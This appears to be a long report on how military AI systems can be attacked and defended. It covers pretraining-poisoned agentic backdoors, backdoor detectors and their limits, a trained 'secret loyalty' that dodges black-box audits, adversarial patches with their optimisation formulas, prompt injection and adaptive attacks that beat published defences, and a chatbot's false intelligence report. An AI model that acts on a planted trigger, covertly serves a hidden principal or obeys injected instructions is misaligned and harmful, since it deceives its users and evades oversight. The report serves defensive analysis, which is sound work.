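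Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran that test on agents, which can execute commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a set of 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the full set. Each model then went through three rounds of clean training: imitating good answers, choosing between better and worse answers, and practising command-line tasks that a program could check. The attack counted as a success if the agent responded to the trigger with a command that would run the attacker's program.

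They counted an attack as successful if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts at a task. When the trigger was ordinary text of a kind that the user's own request would contain, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.7 per cent of tasks. The figure had been 92.0 per cent after the first round of clean training, so the later rounds did nothing to remove the backdoor. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place in material the agent would read, the figure was 10.5 per cent. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 per cent on ordinary benchmarks and the clean one scored 58.3, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning. On inputs without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

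Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. It is unknown whether the rise continues in commercial models, which are far bigger, but there was no sign of it levelling off.

The ordinary trigger also makes the attack easier. If the victim's own files already contain the trigger, the attacker needs access only to the training data, not the control over live inputs that the NIST taxonomy lists as a second requirement. A place name or unit designation might work as a trigger in military documents, although this experiment didn't test that.

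Combining these results with the figure of 250 documents would exaggerate them, because a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent meant about 500,000 documents here, 2,000 times as many. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, and the agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of tasks, in a single training run. Allowing 32 attempts also makes the attack look more effective, although an agent that thousands of people use will give an attacker at least that many chances. The experiments so far support two separate claims. One is that a few hundred documents can teach a large model a crude behaviour, and the other is that a much larger poisoning campaign can teach a small model dangerous behaviour that lasts.

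Safety training can even make a backdoor harder to detect. In earlier work on models with deliberately planted backdoors, training on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers. An armed force that continues training a downloaded model on its own clean data should therefore not assume this will remove a backdoor.

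### How defenders look for a backdoor

Engineers can first remove bad examples before training begins. AutoDetect, the filter the Dutch paper is named after, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Because the network has learned from ordinary photographs, it rebuilds a strange patch badly. The filter divides each image into small overlapping squares, finds the square with the largest rebuilding error, and flags the image if that error is unusually high compared with a sample of clean images. For the military dataset, 99 clean images were enough.

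Liezenga and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well the filter separates poisoned images from clean ones. AUROC is the probability that the filter rates a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AutoDetect scored 0.94 on the military images. However, it did much worse on patches smaller than the squares it examined, and on large civilian photo sets it could barely detect the smallest patches. It also checks only for patches, so a clean-label attack would probably get past it.

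Often the buyer has only the finished model and never sees the training data. American intelligence agencies have the same problem, and in 2020 their research arm, IARPA, began a programme called TrojAI to address it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results, using "Trojan" to mean a backdoor. NIST and other test teams prepared collections of clean and tampered models, and competing research groups, which could not see the test set, submitted software to tell them apart. The rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to text, object detection, malware analysis and, by April 2024, large language models.

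The competitors settled on two main approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the defender has a collection of known clean and tampered models to compare. In a large model, the few weights that carry the backdoor don't stand out among billions of others.

Trigger inversion searches for a planted trigger by working backwards from the model's output. For an image classifier, the defender picks a label, such as "truck", searches for the smallest change that makes the model output "truck" whatever the picture shows, and repeats this for every other label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the rest, that change may be a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, but it requires a great deal of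 computing. It is harder to apply to a language model, which has no short list of labels to work through and a practically unlimited number of possible trigger phrases.

A recovered trigger may also be hard to recognise. In a 2024 competition, one of the TrojAI test teams used image generators to turn recovered triggers into clearer pictures, and 100 people then chose from eight possible descriptions. Of these people, 92 per cent correctly identified a clownfish, but only 5 per cent identified a texture of elephant skin, which is worse than guessing. An investigator could therefore know that a detector has a backdoor without knowing which camouflage pattern activates it.

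Other methods examine the activity inside the network. Høyheim and colleagues calculate how much each input feature contributes to each decision, group decisions that the network reached in similar ways, and look for a group in which one feature dominates. They can then cut the connections that carry the trigger. Their method needs data in which the trigger already appears (1 per cent of samples was enough in their experiments), and they developed it on a network with about 10,500 weights. TrojAI's testers achieved a median AUROC of 0.99 with a related technique on language models, but they trained their probes on known triggers.

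| Method | What the defender needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data (AutoDetect) | The training images and a small clean sample | Misses small patches and other kinds of poison |
| Weight analysis | The weights, and ideally known clean and tampered models | Weakens as models grow |
| Trigger inversion | The weights, ordinary inputs and a guess at the trigger's form | Slow, and confused by natural flaws |
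| Activity analysis | The weights and data containing the trigger | Of little use until the trigger turns up |
| Questioning the model | Its answers, and a guess at the trigger or beneficiary | Finds only what the questioner thinks of |

### What TrojAI found after years of competitions

Detectors that did very well in the competitions could still fail on slightly different models. In the language-model round, the four best teams separated clean from tampered models perfectly, but the tampered models all had backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely, falling to roughly chance in the worst case. The sample was small, and in an earlier round on question answering the typical drop in performance was slight. But an attacker can choose how reliable to make a backdoor, and one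 that works half the time may be good enough if the trigger appears in the model's input every day.

Detectors also tended to overfit, picking up peculiarities of one competition round that did not carry over to the next. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until their developers substantially rebuilt them. Combining detectors from different teams improved results on the test models, but not always on models set aside for a later check.

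A more basic problem is that backdoor detectors can also flag clean models. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as evidence of a cow, even though nobody planted a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural Trojans", and an enemy who discovers one can exploit it just like a planted trigger. Flagging them helps testers find ordinary safety flaws, but it seriously hinders an investigator who must decide whether a foreign state tampered with a model, since the same alarm can result from sabotage or from training photographs with too little variety.

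Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. The techniques from TrojAI's last year, such as further training and cutting out suspicious parts of the network, can lower the attack success rate, but they cannot show that no backdoor remains. Høyheim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that nobody can guarantee a model is free of backdoors. TrojAI did not evaluate agents or models much larger than seven billion parameters, and its report calls the situation with today's large language models a security crisis. A programme manager who hopes for a successor programme has some reason to use strong language, but the competition results also support the concern.

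### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and a detector catches 95 per cent of backdoored models but wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. These figures are invented, and a 95 per cent detection rate is generous for large language models.

Out of 100,000 models, 100 are tampered with and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 99,900 clean ones, or 4,995. The chance that a flagged model is tampered with is

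95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019, or about 2 per cent.

A force that threw out every flagged model would discard about 53 sound ones for each bad one. It would do better to examine flagged models more closely. If a second detector with the same error rates also flags a model, and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that the model is bad rises to about 27 per cent. Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because a natural shortcut can cause both to flag a sound model.

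The assumed rate of backdoors matters just as much. If a force has reason to think that 1 in 10 models from a supplier contains a backdoor, the same single alarm means a 68 per cent chance of tampering. An investigator can therefore learn more from a model's origin than from a second test.

False alarms are much quicker to check when the detector examines training images than when it examines models. A person can see within seconds whether a flagged photograph has a strange patch on it, whereas specialists may need weeks to examine a flagged model. This is a good reason to search the data first, if the buyer can get it.

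A model that passes is not necessarily safe either. With the invented figures, only about 1 in 19,000 models that pass would have been tampered with, but this calculation assumes that attackers do not adapt. A foreign intelligence service can test backdoors against published detectors until it finds one they miss, and TrojAI has also made its datasets public.

### Secret loyalties

A typical backdoor links one trigger to one response, whereas a model with a secret loyalty would covertly advance the interests of a person or organisation, its hidden principal, in whatever way a situation allowed. For example, an intelligence assistant loyal to a rival state might consistently play down that state's capabilities. The principal could also be a domestic politician or the head of an AI company, in which case the loyalty would endanger the country but would not be foreign interference.

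Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a limited form of secret loyalty into three sizes of Qwen, an openly available Chinese model. They trained the models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user had already shown extreme views of a certain kind, and otherwise to behave like ordinary assistants. In test conversations that met the condition, the behaviour appeared about 70 per cent of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not meet the condition, and in at most 1 per cent when the politician was someone else.

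The researchers then acted as auditors with black-box access. They questioned the models in five ways, which included asking directly and starting an answer for the model to finish. When the auditors did not know the principal, they found nothing, even if they knew what kind of conversation would activate the loyalty. When they knew the principal, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts, and most techniques exposed it rarely or never. An automated auditor did no better. An auditor would therefore need to list the plausible beneficiaries and test for loyalty to each one. For a military model, that list might not be very long.

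Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with harmless ones and asked another language model to rate 100 random samples for how worrying they were. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples that received the worst rating were poisoned. At 3.1 per cent, one of three was. The counts are tiny, and 100 random samples from the first mixture would include about twelve poisoned ones, so the rating model probably gave its worst rating to fewer than half of them. Still, a single bad conversation is enough to start an investigation. Planting the loyalty also took around 60,000 training examples, while an ordinary fixed-phrase backdoor in the same model took fewer than 1,000. An attacker who wants more flexible behaviour may therefore have to leave more evidence in the data.

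The demonstration therefore shows that a narrow loyalty is possible and that questioning alone is a poor way to find it. It did not test white-box audits. The loyalty was also fragile, because some of the models hardly ever showed it in the automated auditor's conversations, which differed from those in training.

A model that schemes for a foreign government on its own initiative, without any trigger, is still conjecture. Banerjee and Aarne take the danger seriously. They judge that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme this way, but think this could change soon. Simple backdoors don't require these abilities, so they are a more immediate concern for a military buyer.

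### Known cases

Banerjee and Aarne argue that such attacks already happen outside the laboratory. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on that text. Users could afterwards get around the model's restrictions. The account they cite is partly Pliny's own. If it is accurate, one person without inside access influenced a leading commercial model.

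The attacker in that case was an individual, and the target was a civilian chatbot. The case and the experiments described above show that language models are vulnerable, and intelligence services are presumably interested in exploiting them, but none of this public evidence confirms that a state has put a backdoor into a fielded military model. An intelligence service that had done so would want to keep its access secret until it needed it.

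Banerjee and Aarne think states are currently unlikely to invest much in degrading rival models, partly because AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. That reasoning applies less well to a targeting system that an armed force already uses in war.

### Provenance and signed datasets

Because a finished model is so hard to inspect, there is a strong case for controlling its training data. Data provenance is the record of where each example came from and who has handled it since. Hu and colleagues conclude that the origin of the training text should count as part of an agent's security. Banerjee and Aarne want auditable records of which data went into which model, and filters for poisoned content. Filters alone are unlikely to be enough. If a few hundred documents can compromise a model, a filter that removes 99 per cent of an attacker's 30,000 documents still lets 300 through.

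A digital signature protects part of the record. The owner of a dataset runs the files through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The owner signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the files are the ones the owner signed. This stops an attacker from passing off a fake copy of a well-known dataset, provided that engineers get the public key from a trustworthy source and run the check. It also exposes any changes to the files between the labelling firm and the training computers.

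A signature cannot show that the data was accurate when it was signed. If a bribed labeller marks launchers as vans, the owner signs the wrong labels along with the right ones. If an enemy places decoys where a drone will film them, the footage is authentic but misleading. Signing earlier helps a little. For example, if the camera signs each image and each labeller signs each batch, investigators can trace a bad label to a person. Having a second firm label a random sample would make bribery more expensive. None of these measures protects a system from false data it receives once in use.

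Provenance records are perhaps most valuable after a suspected compromise. If a force learns that a foreign intelligence service had recruited someone at a labelling firm, it can look up which batches that person handled and which models were trained on them, then retrain those models without the suspect batches. If it had no records, it would have to distrust every model trained on data from that firm.

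How much of the training data can be traced depends on the system. A vehicle detector may learn from tens of thousands of images, most of them taken by the military or its contractors, and tracing each one is tedious but possible. A general-purpose language model learns from hundreds of billions of tokens written by people nobody can identify, so its data can't be traced this way. The military customer usually has to rely on what the developer says about the data, and a developer in a rival state may not tell it anything.

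For language models, a military also has to limit what a backdoor could do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolation, with as few permissions as the task allows, and requiring software or a person to approve risky commands. These checks work whatever the trigger was, because the agent still has to issue the command. They do less for an assistant that only writes summaries, because it issues no risky commands and a false sentence in an intelligence report is hard to tell from a true one.

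## Deceiving systems while they are in use

A rival without access to the training data can still attack a finished model through its inputs. It might paint a pattern on a truck, broadcast a false navigation signal or publish a forged photograph. Researchers can fool image recognition almost at will on a computer but have much more trouble outdoors, and no public evidence confirms that a computed pattern has fooled a military AI system in combat. But armies routinely use decoys and false signals, and the software that sorts intelligence processes much material that an enemy could have written.

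### How an attacker finds a change that fools the model

Training searches for the weights w that make the loss L as small as possible. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves w alone and looks for a small change δ to the frame x that makes L as large as possible:

maximise over δ: L(f(x + δ; w), y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

Here y is the correct label, and the limit ε keeps the change too small for a person to notice. To find δ, the attacker calculates the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the error, and by how much. The simplest technique, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the error.

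Tiny changes to an image can be enough to fool a model because their effects add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values. Suppose a slight change to any one of them moves the model's score by 0.001. If an attacker chooses every change to push the score in the same direction, it moves by about 3.1. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.06. A detector that copes well with a dirty lens can therefore still fail against an attacker.

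An attacker outside the network cannot edit the camera's pixels, so it has to alter the scene. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a pattern that the attacker prints or paints on an object. The drone's distance and angle keep changing, and so does the light, but the pattern stays the same. The attacker therefore simulates many views and looks for the patch p that causes the largest average error across them:

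maximise over p: average over views t of L(f(A(x, p, t); w), y)

A(x, p, t) is the frame with the patch in it as the camera would record it under viewing conditions t. The patch has to be a compromise, because fine detail that works at 20 metres may blur into grey at 200, while a coarse pattern that stays visible at 200 may be less effective up close. Its colours also have to be printable. Researchers have still made objects that deceive models under varied viewing conditions, including a 3D-printed turtle that a model classified as a rifle.

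### How much the attacker needs to know

An attacker needs the model's weights (white-box access) to calculate the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker can train a substitute model, compute the attack on that, and hope it also fools the real one. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much this weakens the attack in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. Their study for RAND, an American research organisation, is still the main sceptical work on the subject.

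One experiment used the fast gradient sign method to attack a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. Without an attack, the classifier was right 73 per cent of the time.

| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
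| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent, so even the attacker with no inside knowledge made the classifier nearly useless. Keeping the classifier's details secret raised its accuracy under attack by ten percentage points. Blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera raised accuracy only from 18 to 20 per cent.

The conditions favored the attacker, who could change every pixel. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that any substitute model trained on similar pictures resembles the target. A substitute for a detector trained on secret infrared footage would probably resemble it less. Zhang and colleagues recommend protecting the weights and training data first, since a rival that steals either can compute a better attack.

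Two defences against such an attacker had significant drawbacks. An owner who fears theft could train several models and switch to a new one when needed, but each model then gets less data. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored 10 to 12 per cent under the black-box attack, worse than the single model. Scrambling the pixels before the model received them made attacks much less effective, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent.

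### Why RAND doubted that hiding from AI was practical

The RAND team then tried the attack outdoors. They put patches on a Jeep and beside its route, then drove it around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from as high as 400 feet. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the three detectors. In the digital version, the patches cut detection almost to zero. In the desert, the patches could still cause the detectors to misplace the Jeep, for example by registering it as two objects. Above roughly 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared.

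Zhang and colleagues concluded that at realistic distances a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules out moving vehicles. An object's apparent width is roughly its real width divided by its distance, so with the same camera a half-metre patch that works at 100 feet would have to be 125 metres wide at 25,000 feet. But surveillance aircraft carry stronger lenses than a hobby drone, and a lens that makes a Jeep large enough to recognise also enlarges the patch. Distance still makes the attack harder, because the pattern has finer detail than the vehicle's outline, but against a good camera the patch could probably be smaller than a football field.

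Video gives the defender many chances. At 30 frames a second, an attack that succeeds in 99 per cent of frames still fails about once every 3.3 seconds, which the researchers considered enough to track a vehicle. They state that this assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames look almost the same, so a patch that fools one will often fool the next, and the gaps between failures could be much longer.

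The same study also covered synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night. Simulated foot-wide metal reflectors on top of military vehicles lowered the detector's score for finding and identifying the vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. After retraining on pictures that included the reflectors, the detector scored 56. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, so an army that uses them to hide a vehicle may draw attention to it.

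The comparison with older methods was clearest for sound. Software that identified speakers in Mandarin recordings was right 82 per cent of the time on average. A sophisticated computed attack reduced this to 70 per cent, ordinary static to 56 per cent, and a lower sampling rate to 32 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers had borrowed an attack designed against transcription software. They also mention a newer technique, FAKEBOB, that succeeded over the air in 70 to 100 per cent of tests, although such experiments are usually done in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

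Much of RAND's argument is that attackers have better options than deceiving the AI alone. Someone who can transmit false radar echoes can deceive the human analyst as well as the software, so they have little reason to send a signal that fools only the software. An intruder who has reached the network can do more damage than altering a few pixels would. Smith and Ingram, and the National Academies committee, also put ordinary cyber security first. An intruder might still prefer to alter pixels, because that is harder to notice than a crash. RAND did not test attacks delivered through the network.

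A trick usually stops being useful after the defender discovers it, because engineers can retrain the model on it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that retraining takes days to weeks, and that installing the software update then takes hours and training personnel takes weeks. They can't estimate how long the defender will take to notice the trick. Hiding an object from the system triggers no alarm, so the defender may find out only through a spot check or by chance.

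### Evidence since the RAND study

In 2019 Harvard's Belfer Center named the military as one of the five areas that attacks on AI would affect most immediately. RAND's finding only partly contradicts this, because its study covered hiding and left decoys for later work. RAND also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original papers had shown only their best examples.

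Physical tests outside the laboratory have mostly supported the sceptics. Dakota Digital Academy describes a sweater with a swirling pattern that hides its wearer from object-recognition software in controlled settings but generally fails against real surveillance. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on particular functions of particular cars, but the overall success rate was much lower than the academic papers had suggested. One likely reason is that many of the cars keep a detected sign in memory, so an attacker has to fool them from the first sighting onward.

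Car makers, unlike designers of missile seekers, do not expect an enemy to attack their products. The study still suggests that results from testing a model alone are a poor guide to the whole system, which may be more or less vulnerable than they indicate. An attacker who studies one particular product may do much better than the average.

### SABER

*Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, says that most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings. To find out what happens in the field, DARPA's programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is building a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. According to DARPA's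 *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says that there is no well-developed way to test fielded systems for such weaknesses, and that DARPA has not fully explored how an enemy might combine several kinds of attack.

The design goes beyond RAND's in useful ways. The ground vehicle carries colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the drone carries colour and thermal cameras, so the red team has to consider several sensors. DARPA also varies how much information the red team receives about the target, to compare levels of access. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), DARPA also welcomes teams that specialise in cyber attacks because it will combine them with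 teams that build deceptive objects. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian criticised earlier work for concentrating too much on the model and neglecting the sensors, data links and surroundings.

He described a schedule of about two years. The team plans for four months, then spends nine months on four exercises with ground vehicles. It then repeats the exercises with drones and writes up its methods. Contractors have only recently started. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million award to the company. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced its own two-year, $4 million contract, which includes field tests.

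DARPA does not appear to have published any results as of early October 2026. If the schedule began with these contracts, the ground-vehicle exercises would finish around the first half of 2027. The most interesting findings may remain secret, since a list of patterns that stop American vehicles would also help an enemy.

### Deception on the battlefield

In 2023 satellite photographs showed car tyres spread across the wings of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Many observers guessed that the crews wanted protection from small drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation: many image-recognition models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Moore was in a good position to know how such models react, but no public evidence shows that the tyres caused a missile to miss a bomber.

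Ukraine's drone raid on Russian air bases in June 2025 did not show whether tyres on a bomber's wings can defeat automatic recognition. Ukrainian footage showed drones reaching bombers with tyres on their wings, but human pilots steered at least part of those flights. If the tyres do work, they support RAND's view that cheap, old-fashioned methods can be effective. Using them requires no gradients or stolen weights, only a reasonable guess that the training photographs showed bombers with clean wings. The remedy would also be cheap, because engineers could add tyres to those photographs.

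Decoys have a longer record. Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The officials had a reason to promote the story, and the copies evidently fooled people watching drone video, not an AI system. But a detector trained to recognize launchers would probably mistake a good copy for a real one too. Because such software can search far more video than people can watch, it may send commanders more false targets than they have time to check.

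Navigation signals are easier to fake. Jamming drowns out a satellite signal, whereas spoofing replaces it with an imitation that makes the receiver calculate a false position. Ukrainian forces use spoofing against Russian attack drones, some of which have strayed into Belarus. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime analysis firm Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted navigation signals in and around the Gulf, and tracking maps wrongly showed some of them on land. There is strong evidence that interference happened but weaker evidence of who caused each incident, and neither case shows that an AI model made a wrong decision as a result.

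These attacks affect military AI in two indirect ways. They encourage armies to fit drones with cameras that can navigate or follow a target without satellites, and the enemy's next step is to deceive those cameras. They also put false ship positions into the tracking feeds that decision-support systems use.

### False data in decision-support systems

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that a decision-support system becomes more useful but also more exposed as it takes in more data. Military sensors rarely cover everything, so armies also use commercial and public sources, some of which anyone can add to. A false report received while the system is in use doesn't change the model, as data poisoning does, and damages only the answers that rely on it.

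Forged war images are already common. CBS News' *Disinformation campaign uses fake footage to claim attack on USS Eisenhower* reported that pro-Chinese and pro-Russian accounts helped spread doctored pictures and videos online after the Houthis falsely claimed in 2024 to have struck the aircraft carrier Eisenhower. During the Iran conflict, a clip showed another carrier, the Abraham Lincoln, on fire. The news agency AFP found that the clip was AI-generated and matched an Instagram post from August 2025, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *U.S. Rejects Iranian Claim It Hit USS Abraham Lincoln*. A second clip came from real footage of a ship that burned in San Diego in 2020.

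These fakes were aimed at the public. The US Navy can call its own carrier to find out whether the ship is on fire. A forged photograph of an enemy missile launcher would be much harder to check, because the enemy would not confirm whether the photograph is real.

Chatbots can repeat false stories. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots on false claims that had circulated in June 2025. Of 330 answers, 94 (about 28 per cent) contained false information, 198 corrected the claim and 38 did neither. The false claim they repeated most often was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. Nobody had to hack the chatbots to get this story into their answers. Newer models may do better, and an intelligence analyst has sources that a public chatbot does not.

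### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026 the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that turned out to be wrong. It called off the operation. CNN broke the story on 18 September. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that the intelligence described the ship as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes.

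Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* recounts the events CNN reported. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were reportedly in the air by the time officials looked at the intelligence more closely.

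Nothing in this account suggests that China or anyone else planted the mistake, so it does not count as foreign interference. The evidence for the incident is credible but narrow, because the later articles all repeat CNN's and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. The retellings have also added details. Homeland Security News Wire writes that analysts thought the components were going to Iran, but The Straits Times' account of CNN's story gives no destination. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Whether it was commercial may matter little, since a former official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

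A rival could deliberately set off the same sequence of events with a false manifest or a planted message that led the chatbot to the wrong conclusion. The answer was harder to doubt because it was formatted as a standard report, which readers usually expect a person to have checked. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. As with target coordinates, the remedy is to link each important claim to its original source and have someone check it.

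### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection exploits the way a language model receives its owner's instructions, the user's question and the documents it has to read as one continuous stream of text. Developers train the model to give priority to the owner's instructions, but a well-written sentence in a document can override that training. Ordinary database software can keep commands and data strictly apart. The NCSC warned in December 2025 that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely, because language models have no such separation.

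People already hide instructions in documents to influence AI systems that read them. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden text telling AI reviewers to be positive, presumably in case a referee gave the paper to a chatbot. An intelligence service could hide similar instructions in a technical manual or a leaked memo that it expects foreign analysts to collect.

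Defences look better in their developers' own tests than against a determined opponent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although many of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A military buyer should therefore ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and had time to attack it.

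As with backdoors, it is safer to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. One assistant can read untrusted documents without access to secret files or outgoing messages, and pass only a short, restricted answer to a second assistant that has such access. This makes leaks harder but does little to prevent a false summary. Even a perfect defence against hidden instructions would not protect against documents whose contents are deliberately false.

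### What a second sensor is worth

Sensor fusion combines several sensors so that a trick against one of them is not enough. Suppose an enemy's camouflage defeats a camera 30 per cent of the time and a radar 30 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together in

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 per cent of cases.

If one trick fools both on the same occasions, they fail together 30 per cent of the time and the second sensor adds nothing. Driving the vehicle under a bridge would be such a trick. Real cases lie somewhere between. For two sensors that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ, the chance of a joint failure is

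p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p at 0.3 and ρ at 0.5, it is 19.5 per cent, more than twice the figure for independent sensors.

The benefit of using two sensors also depends on how the system combines their detections. It can report a target when either sensor detects one, or only when both do. The table is based on the assumption that a decoy also fools each sensor 30 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Hidden vehicle escapes (independent) | Decoy passes as real (independent) | Either result, if one trick fools both |
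|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 9% | 51% | 30% |
| Both must agree | 51% | 9% | 30% |

A detection rule that makes launchers harder to hide also makes decoys more effective. A force that fears missing a launcher may sensibly use that rule when searching and a stricter one before it fires.

Zhang and colleagues favour combining different types of sensors because a printed patch does not affect radar, but they warn against simple majority votes among them. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, which had lidar, radar and a camera. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of the woman at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore had too little history to predict that she would cross its path. They recommend keeping one continuous record for each object and adding every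 new detection to it, whatever label the sensor gives.

Independent sources matter just as much for written intelligence. Ten websites that repeat one forged document are one source, and a system that counts them as ten becomes overconfident. The chatbot in the Chinese ship case had both public and secret information and still gave the wrong answer.

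## Espionage against models, data and designs

An exact copy of a detector gives an enemy the best chance of fooling it, and theft is the surest way to get one. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model, but the companies that make these models probably could not keep out a major intelligence service that made the theft a priority. The losses on public record are engineers' documents, a few leaked model files, and model answers that rivals collected in bulk through ordinary accounts.

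### What each target is worth to a rival

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a working copy without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs suitable computers and the model's design, but may be able to infer the design from the structure of the weights. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group that works on protecting models from states, points out in *Security* (2025) that a thief can also remove the safety training, so the copy will help with things the original refuses to do.

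When a military model is stolen, white-box access may matter more than free use. A rival can test camouflage or planted sentences against the model in private, so the owner never sees the failed attempts that might have served as a warning.

A rival who steals training data can learn where a detector's gaps are and how the data was gathered. If the data includes a labelled infrared photograph of the rival's own missile launcher, the rival learns that somebody photographed it, from what angle and how sharply. That may be enough to work out which satellite or informant to look for. The software that cleans the data is valuable too. Banerjee and Aarne describe an invented scenario in which Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials at an AI company, work out what its data filters let through, and then publish poisoned code designed to pass those filters.

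Source code and training methods are harder to guard than weights because they are small. Thiergart notes that a valuable method may be only a couple of lines of code. A later RAND report adds that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas a company can keep its weights in one place. Stolen methods also stay useful longer than stolen weights, since a rival can apply them to its next model.

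Queries to a military chatbot can reveal plans. A single question may mean little, but if hundreds of logistics officers start asking about fuel storage at the same three ports, anyone reading the logs can guess where the force is going. Stealing the model would not give a rival this information. Deleting the logs quickly would limit the damage from a theft, but it would also remove evidence that investigators need to trace an intruder.

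### Break-ins and recruits

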